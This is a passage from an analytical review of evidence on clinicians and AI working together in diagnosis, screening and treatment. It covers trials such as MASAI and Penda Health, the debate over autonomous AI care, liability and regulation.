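Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from physicians and LLMs without any discussion between them. They used more than 2,000 vignettes for which physicians had already submitted about 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses to the Human Diagnosis Project. Five LLMs produced lists for the same cases, and the researchers combined the lists by computer to simulate different kinds of groups. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single LLMs, groups of physicians and groups of LLMs. Even one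 clinician combined with one LLM did better than either alone, according to *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, a summary by CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco.

Combining ranked lists of diagnoses can cancel out errors, as an invented example shows. A woman has a blood clot in her lung. The doctor lists pneumonia, a clot and a broken rib, in that order, and the LLM lists heart failure, a clot and pleurisy. If a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one, the clot wins with four points, although neither ranked it first. In the 1,000-case example, a case that both got wrong could not be recovered. Ranked lists can recover some of those cases if the doctor and the LLM make different mistakes. If both had put pneumonia first, it would have won with six points.

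This is a gain over the better member, but nobody in the study had to accept the group's answer. A hospital that showed the combined list to a doctor and let the doctor decide would again depend on that doctor's r and w.

### Advice that shows its own reliability

A clinician who can tell which advice is reliable will accept more of the good advice and less of the bad, which raises r and lowers w. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested whether doctors can do this during colonoscopy. Ten expert and 11 less experienced endoscopists watched 504 videos, each showing one growth in the bowel, and judged whether it was an adenoma. At least two weeks later, they watched the same videos with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Laboratory examination of the tissue gave the correct answer.

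The AI did not explain its reasoning, but its diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, or disappear. The doctors correctly treated an unstable answer as hesitation and a stable one as confidence. The table shows how accurate the AI was at each level of apparent confidence, and how often doctors who had first disagreed with it switched to its diagnosis.

| How confident the AI seemed | AI's accuracy | Doctors switched to its diagnosis |
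|---|---|---|
| Very low | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| Low | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| High | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 90.9% | 88.8% |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 76.8% alone to 80.2% with AI advice. Correct advice multiplied their odds of being right by about 3.5, while incorrect advice cut those odds nearly in half, so the doctors still followed some bad advice. The AI was right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the session with AI always came second, but the doctors received no feedback between sessions.

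Experts gained less than non-experts, and wrong advice hurt them more. They were particularly likely to accept a false suggestion that a growth was an adenoma. Reverberi and colleagues consider this bias prudent, since missing an adenoma is usually worse than mistaking a harmless growth for one.

They also conclude that the doctors and the AI together outperformed either alone, but this depends on how one scores the growths for which the AI gave no clear answer. By the doctors' reading of its output, the AI was right on 84.9% of the growths it classified, compared with 80.2% for the pair. If every unclear answer counts as an error, the AI's accuracy falls to 72.9%. With an automated reading of the same output, the AI's two accuracy figures are 84.5% and 79.3%.

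The pair seems to have beaten the AI by answering where the AI didn't, not by improving on the answers it gave. In the published counts, across all the doctors and videos, the pair made about 8,490 correct diagnoses and the AI made about 7,710, a difference of about 780. The AI gave no clear answer in about 1,500 viewings. If the doctors were right in more than 52% of those, they gained more than 780 correct diagnoses there, so they must have done worse than the AI on the growths that it did classify. They probably were right that often, because even the diagnoses they made with very low confidence were right 54% of the time.

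### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI that interrupts only when it detects a likely mistake. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The first version of the software, AI Consult, gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background on GPT-4o. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software rates it:

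- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested software that advises on a decision only after the clinician has recorded it. The clinic operator Penda randomly gave the software to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. Those with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly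 29% of visits with AI and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% and 57%, so most errors remained.

The alerts did little at first. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could count how often each group left a red problem unresolved. Early on, both groups left one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the software, and showed each clinician how their record compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7%.

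Pressure to clear red alerts could also make clinicians follow bad ones. The pressure helped here because most of the alerts were sound. In a later trial at Penda, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

A green rating did not reliably mean that a visit was free of errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green rating for the diagnosis. For treatment, the figure was 33.6%.

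The raters also saw only the records, not the patients. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down a detail they already knew, the record improves but the care may not. This seems most likely in history-taking, where errors fell the most, by 32%. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

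Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The later trial measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the software and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result partly because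 the clinics contributed different shares of patients to each group. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% in the comparison group. The estimated benefit was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more.

Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinical officers with AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This may not have produced a clear benefit for patients, for at least two reasons. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients even without AI, which left little room for improvement. The clinical officers also fully followed the advice in red alerts in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. This trial added no incentives to use the software, so its results may be closer to what most clinics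 could expect.

The software may still be worth having. It cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, and Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm attributable to it. But neither study tested the AI alone, so they can show an improvement only over unaided clinicians. Testing it alone would be difficult because the AI depended on what the clinical officer asked, examined and wrote down.

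### Dividing the cases

In breast screening, an AI's risk score can determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the MASAI trial there, according to Lund University, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

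*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two. Double reading of 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 readings. If 900 need one reading and 100 need two, the total is 1,100, or 45% fewer. The reduction measured in the trial was 44.2%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of the two arrangements. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

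| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find but doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These cancers are the main test of the sorting rule, because only one radiologist checks for cancer when the risk score is low. The sensitivity figures count them as missed by screening, so sensitivity for the AI group is 6.4 out of 7.95.

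The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not increase by more than 20%, and it did. The confidence interval for the change ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that interval cancers became rarer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these as descriptive results.

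The benefit to patients is also less certain than the rise in detection suggests. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be dangerous ones that would have appeared later. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. A two-year follow-up is too short to show how many are of each kind.

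The extra detection came without the large increase in false alarms that an "either may flag" rule would produce. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists called back 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A high score led to a reading by a second radiologist instead of immediate further tests.

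Unlike MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial that replaced one of two radiologists with an AI, also tested the AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. The AI alone found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. This suggests adding the radiologist helped, but the intervals overlap.

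Other countries have seen similar gains in detection. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women without a significant change in how many women were called back. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The German and Danish studies did not assign women at random, so other differences may have contributed.

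### The clinician as the AI's adviser

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, reversed the usual roles of clinician and AI. Before some MRI scans, patients receive an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes certain tumours light up. Not everyone can have it safely, so a radiologist may have to guess from a scan without it whether a tumour would light up. Eleven London radiologists made this guess for 100 patients each, half of whom had a tumour that lit up. Within a week, they looked at the same scans again with an AI's prediction.

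The researchers let the radiologists advise the AI by writing a rule that combined the AI's prediction with each radiologist's answer and stated confidence. The rule could also restrict the radiologist's influence to cases where the AI was unsure. They used some cases to set the rule's weights and others to test it. The results below are for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

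| Who decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI, using the radiologist's opinion | 84.1% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| Radiologist, using the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |

The pair did better than the radiologists alone but much worse than the AI when the radiologists made the final decision, and slightly better than the AI when the rule combined their opinions. Both arrangements used the same radiologists and AI, so the 10-point gap comes from how their opinions were combined. The radiologists mainly helped the AI avoid false alarms. Among patients whose tumours did not light up, the AI alone wrongly predicted that 27 in 100 would, and the rule reduced this to 22. Among those whose tumours did light up, the rule missed nine in 100, compared with eight for the AI alone.

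The improvement over the AI was only 1.7 points, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it may not be real. The researchers also calculated it after the radiologists had finished. Ruffle and colleagues therefore provide much stronger evidence that radiologists used the AI badly than that adding their judgment improves on the AI.

Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, used a similar approach to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They had data on 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants and asked medical experts for their own predictions. They then built a "centaur", named after a form of chess in which people and computers play as a team. In its simplest form, the two models are:

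AI alone: risk = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Centaur: risk = c × (clinician's estimate) + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or blood sugar, and the other letters are weights learned from past patients. Adding the clinician's estimate changes all the other weights. For example, if clinicians already take age into account, the centaur can give age less weight of its own. So it can learn to correct for the kind of double counting that misled Agarwal's radiologists. Averaging the two predictions can't make this correction.

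The centaur predicted readmissions better than both the experts and the best AI model, even though the experts were less accurate than the AI. Dean and colleagues show that this advantage shrinks when the clinician's predictions closely follow the AI's or have little relation to the actual outcomes. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve on its predictions, but only by adding information that the model lacks.

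The mixed groups, the brain tumour rule and the centaur all did better than both of their members, and in all three a formula combined the opinions. But none of the formulas decided how to treat a patient. A hospital that used one would need clinicians to give an independent opinion on every case it covered, so the formula would save less of their time than MASAI's sorting rule. The hospital would also have to recalculate the weights when the AI or the staff changed.

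### Choosing an arrangement

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned what the Lahore trial shows about AI, have proposed a framework for choosing among four workflows. The choice depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate, and on how far their errors differ. Both matter in the 1,000-case example too, and on its arithmetic the most accurate arrangement would be:

| | Errors mostly the same | Errors often different |
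|---|---|---|
| Clinician more accurate | Clinician decides, and the AI adds little | Clinician decides, with advice from the AI where it is reliable |
| AI more accurate | AI's answer stands, and the clinician adds little | AI's answer stands unless the clinician's opinion is strong enough to change it |

The brain tumour study fits this well. The AI was about 13 points more accurate than the radiologists. The published rates of agreement imply that the radiologist was right and the AI wrong in very roughly 8% to 10% of readings, so their errors differed enough for the radiologists to be useful. The two criteria therefore favour an AI that takes the radiologist's opinion into account, and that arrangement scored highest. But the weighting rule gained less than 2 points, only a small part of what the radiologists could have added.

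The colonoscopy experiment is harder to classify, because whether it favours letting the AI or the doctor decide depends on how one counts the AI's unclear answers. The doctors were right 76.8% of the time without the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right 84.9% of the time if one ignores its unclear answers, and 72.9% if one counts them as errors.

The criteria work better if a hospital applies them to groups of cases instead of the whole task. In about 70% of viewings, the AI seemed highly or very highly confident, and it was right in 88% of them. If the AI's answer had stood in those cases and the doctors had decided the rest by themselves, overall accuracy would have beaten the 80.2% they achieved together, as long as the doctors were right in more than about 62% of the remaining cases. Those cases were probably harder than average, so the doctors might not have reached their usual 76.8%, but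 that is almost 15 points more than they needed.

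## Whether the clinician should stay in the decision

If an AI is clearly better at a task than the clinicians who use it, a hospital could let it decide alone. The JAMA essay mentioned earlier, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that AI will be good enough to do this for some kinds of medical work by 2030. The prediction covers thinking tasks, not surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures that robots can't yet perform by themselves.

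Medical Economics names the four authors as Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Both could therefore profit if hospitals followed their argument, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but not to dismiss it.

### The argument for AI alone

The essay's argument has three steps:

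1. AI alone is already better than physicians alone at five tasks, or soon will be.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI.
3. A physician who stays involved to correct the AI's errors will therefore make care worse.

For each of the five tasks, the essay cites at least one result in which AI did better, according to Medical Economics and epocrates:

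| Task | Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Diagnosing | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% | 15.9% |
| Choosing tests | Cost per case | 19.1% lower | Baseline |
| Prescribing treatment | Appropriate treatment in simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | Median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

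The figures for gathering information and prescribing come from AMIE, a Google system that researchers tested in 159 simulated consultations. Only the insulin trial measured the care of real patients, and adjusting a dose is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but their evidence for the second step is no newer. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments only covers work up to mid-2023, and the trial in which GPT-4 outscored its users took place later that year.

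Better AI probably strengthens the second step, though. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example improves from 850 correct answers to 950, while the clinician alone still gets 800. If their errors are independent, both are right in 760 cases, only the AI in 190, only the clinician in 40, and neither in 10. Working with the earlier AI, a clinician with r = 0.8 and w = 0.2 got 62 more cases right than the AI alone. With the improved AI, the same clinician gets 944 right, six fewer than the AI alone. To do better than the AI, this clinician would have to accept more than 83% of the AI's useful corrections. The dermatologists in the melanoma study accepted 55%, and the physicians who used CORA accepted 64%.

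Even so, 944 is far more than the 800 the clinician gets right alone. The essay predicts that pairs will do worse than the AI alone, not that they will become malignant melds.

The essay also cites the review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding supports a weaker conclusion than the third step, because physicians with AI can fail to outperform AI alone without doing worse. A physician who adds nothing wastes time and money but doesn't make the decisions less accurate.

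Chess is another precedent. Human-AI teams were once the strongest players, but by 2017 AI alone had overtaken the best of them, according to Medical Economics. However, a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI may have none about a patient's home or how ill they look. Clinicians can supply this kind of information, as they did in the transplant study.

Some physicians accept that the essay could be right. Prasad, a physician, describes his colleagues' online response to the essay as fierce, but he calls it "absolutely possible" that a doctor with AI will do worse than AI alone.

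### The case for keeping the clinician

The American College of Physicians and the American Medical Association (AMA) want AI to assist physicians, not replace them. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a framework that the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society. According to the framework, individual tasks will change, but physicians will remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

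According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* article, Whyte also objected that some of the studies the essay cites were only simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion. Emanuel replied that the essay was predicting what AI would be able to do in four years.

The physician Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, concedes more than the AMA does. He accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and he expects it will eventually make sense of messy real cases too. But he argues that doctors do many other things that patients value. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose other work the hotel may discover only after it has replaced him with an automatic door.

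In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite an estimate that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. The estimate shows that leaving care as it is does harm, but not how many of the misdiagnosed patients an AI working alone would have diagnosed correctly.

A separate ethical argument would apply even to a very accurate AI. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, draw on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They argue that AI can help with the first two, but that the third depends on the patient's values and circumstances.

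Suppose an 84-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat. A blood thinner would make a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely. An AI might estimate both risks better than her doctor can. But whether she should take the drug also depends on how much she fears each outcome and what she is willing to put up with to avoid it.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues also argue that an AI can't be morally responsible for a decision, because it can't understand moral norms, act consciously or accept blame. They therefore call for "meaningful human control", which means more than a clinician approving the output. Their five requirements are that clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, clinicians can trace and understand the output, patients know about the AI, and clinicians keep authority over the decision.

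These requirements would protect the doctor's right to reject a recommendation that didn't suit the patient, and the patient's right to object to the AI's role. Patients can't object if they don't know that software chose the treatment.

The argument is strongest for choices about treatment. The woman's values affect whether she should take a blood thinner, but not whether a scan shows bleeding in her brain. A hospital could accept the AI's reading of the scan and still have a doctor discuss treatment with her. That compromise would not settle the dispute, because the essay's five tasks include prescribing and managing chronic disease, where medical facts and personal values are hard to separate.

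Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that refusing, without justification, to use a tool that reduces errors would be a failure of professional responsibility. They also cite a study in which clinicians accepted an AI's agreement uncritically, which led to "false confirmation" errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions. Keeping a clinician in the decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the clinician controls it.

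### From test cases to real patients

The essay's first step depends on whether an AI that does better in tests would also do better with real patients. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has produced some of the most striking test results, and *Science* published a peer-reviewed study of it in October 2026.

Most medical AI receives all the information about a patient at once, but Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO has to ask for it. A simulated panel of clinical experts chooses what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, revises its list of possible diagnoses when results arrive, and decides whether it needs more tests.

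The results appear in a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*:

| Cases | Physicians' resources | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | No reference material | 83% | 22% |
| The same collection | Textbooks and internet searches | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency admissions in the United States | Not stated | 80% | 47% |

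Denying physicians their usual resources exaggerated the AI's lead. With textbooks and the internet, they trailed it by 47 points instead of 61. If the physicians in the two comparisons were otherwise similar, the restriction accounted for almost a quarter of the 61-point gap. The AI's lead was even smaller, at 33 points, for the emergency admissions. That is still a large lead, but the drop suggests that results from rare and puzzling cases are a poor guide to how much better an AI would be in everyday work.

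The choice of physicians also helped the AI. They were generalists, but a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. 박 attributes this objection to the technology site TechCrunch. A fairer test of the essay's argument would compare MAI-DxO with the doctors it would replace.

Nobody in the test had to talk to a patient either. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, used a "gatekeeper" model to supply findings when the AI or a physician requested them. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or be too frightened to answer. Nearly everyone in a collection of difficult published cases also has something seriously wrong, so the collection can't show how often the AI would send a healthy person for needless tests.

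These figures compare physicians with the AI, not with physicians who use it. They support the first step of the essay's argument but can't show whether adding a physician would worsen MAI-DxO's results. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

An April 2026 study from Harvard and the same hospital came closer to everyday conditions. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing past emergency patients at several points between arrival and admission. These were real cases, but doctors and nurses had already examined the patients and decided what to write down.

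The two sides disagree most about the Oxford trial of laypeople using chatbots. Wachter sees it as evidence that patients don't know which details matter, so a doctor has to draw them out. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study" because participants were describing someone else's symptoms. In their example, a participant reads that the patient has the worst headache of their life but tells the chatbot only about a bad headache, whereas someone who had that headache would have said it was the worst of their life.

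They have a point, but the same objection applies to some of their own evidence. They cite AMIE to show that AI can gather information better than physicians, but AMIE's patients were actors, who were also describing symptoms they didn't have. Actors who have prepared a role may do this better than the Oxford participants did, and better than sick people, who are often in pain or confused.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's better evidence is a study of 461 real visits that Zeltzer and colleagues published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendations. The physicians' final recommendations were worse on average than the AI's.

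This is the result one would expect from the essay's argument, and nobody had selected the facts for the AI in advance. But physicians who had access to the AI's advice may not have read it. The visits were also for common acute complaints, according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, so the result may not hold for a patient with several serious illnesses.

The essay also offers little evidence about whether patients recover. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, argues that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient gets the treatment and the treatment works. In the later Kenyan trial, for example, better treatment plans did not clearly improve patients' recovery. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*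 (2026) likewise concludes that the recent trials don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

### Rare errors and better workflows

An AI could make fewer mistakes than a clinician but still do more harm if its mistakes were more serious. The improved AI in the earlier example makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases when working alone. The clinician corrects 32 of them but wrongly overrules the AI in 38 other cases, so the pair makes 56. The pair still does less harm than the AI alone if the AI's mistakes are on average more than about 1.2 times as harmful as the ones the clinician introduces.

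The physician and the AI disagreed in 199 of the 461 visits, and in 111 of these at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's recommendation was the worse one in 71 cases and the AI's in 40. Using the AI's recommendation every time would have helped 71 patients and hurt 40. That policy would have been more harmful only if the AI's bad advice was, on average, at least 1.8 times as dangerous as the physicians', which these counts don't measure.

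There is no good evidence that AI errors are generally more serious than doctors' errors. The essay acknowledges that physicians matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies, including some on cases with unusual features, and that LLMs can behave unpredictably when researchers try to make them fail. These findings are reasons to look for dangerous AI mistakes in particular kinds of cases, but they don't show that a doctor would catch those mistakes.

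A better workflow could change the comparison without making the clinician or the AI more accurate. The redesigned GPT-4 trial brought physicians from far below the AI's score to about the same score. Physicians who only match the AI today may fall behind as it improves, which would support the essay's argument, but workflows can improve too. In the invented example, the clinician might make far fewer than 38 harmful changes and keep many of the 32 useful ones if allowed to overrule the AI only with information it lacked, such as an examination finding.

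Such a rule would also make clinicians' work easier. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, warns that AI meant to assist doctors can impose an "almost superhuman" burden on them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). A doctor who must judge every recommendation has to know when the software is wrong and when their own instincts are wrong.

A trial to settle the dispute would have to assign similar patients to the AI alone, to clinicians who use it in the ordinary way, and to clinicians working under a better rule. According to the essay, current law, regulation and payment systems limit tests of AI alone in real clinics. These limits are part of the reason regulators lack the evidence they would need to change the rules.

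### Who answers for harm

If an AI treats a patient without a doctor, the patient may not know whom to sue when something goes wrong. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA asked for new liability laws in November 2026. The AMA wants these laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended and to make AI companies carry adequate insurance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular product to be responsible if it causes harm.

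This would reduce the risk that clinicians become "liability sinks" for mistakes they can't control. But it would also weaken one argument for keeping them in the decision, that someone has to answer for it. A patient who can't hold the physician liable would have to turn to the company or the hospital, and could do that just as well if no physician had taken part. The AMA could still argue that accountability involves more than paying damages, because a doctor can also explain what happened, apologise and treat the next patient differently.

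The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, proposes making companies that provide care through AI responsible for that care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the institute's model bill, which would let states license these companies. Some of their systems could diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a human supervising each case. Under the bill, a provider-patient relationship exists when such a service treats someone who relies on it. Courts normally require that relationship in a malpractice case, so the patient would have a clearer basis for suing the company.

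The bill's safeguards look weak. A company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider. If the state did not decide on the application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. An overworked agency could therefore let an AI start treating patients without checking its performance. The test for a full licence also compares the AI only with a human provider, although many patients could see a clinician who uses AI. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

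### What regulators allow

No single US rule requires a doctor to approve everything an AI does. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states license the people who practise medicine. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems for human oversight and hospitals to use them under it, but does not require a doctor to approve every answer.

The FDA has already allowed an AI to make one narrow kind of decision by itself. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, retinal screening software of the kind described earlier, to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. An LLM that could diagnose any illness and choose the treatment would be much harder to test than IDx-DR.

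In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers classifying them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that the scale of independence runs from providing information, such as a health risk score, to acting without a human. The FDA also suggests assessing a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. None of this is binding yet. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance.

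Assessing an AI somewhat like a trainee doctor makes sense if it will act alone. But a system that passes could still do badly with a clinician, as GPT-4 did in its first trial. If a hospital plans to keep a clinician in the decision, regulators would also need to test the two together.

Utah has gone further than most places by letting an AI renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The AI, made by the company Doctronic, is part of a state pilot announced in January 2026. Owens describes autonomous AI care as about to expand rapidly there without any real regulatory structure. Renewing a prescription is a limited decision, since a human has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. But the AI still has to recognise when the patient should stop taking it, and if it fails to, there may be no doctor looking at the case.

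Payment may hold back autonomous care even where the law allows it, because the US system has no category for treatment without a clinician, according to epocrates. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use and pay for it. Until insurers pay for care by AI alone, a clinic may keep a doctor involved mainly so it can bill for the care.
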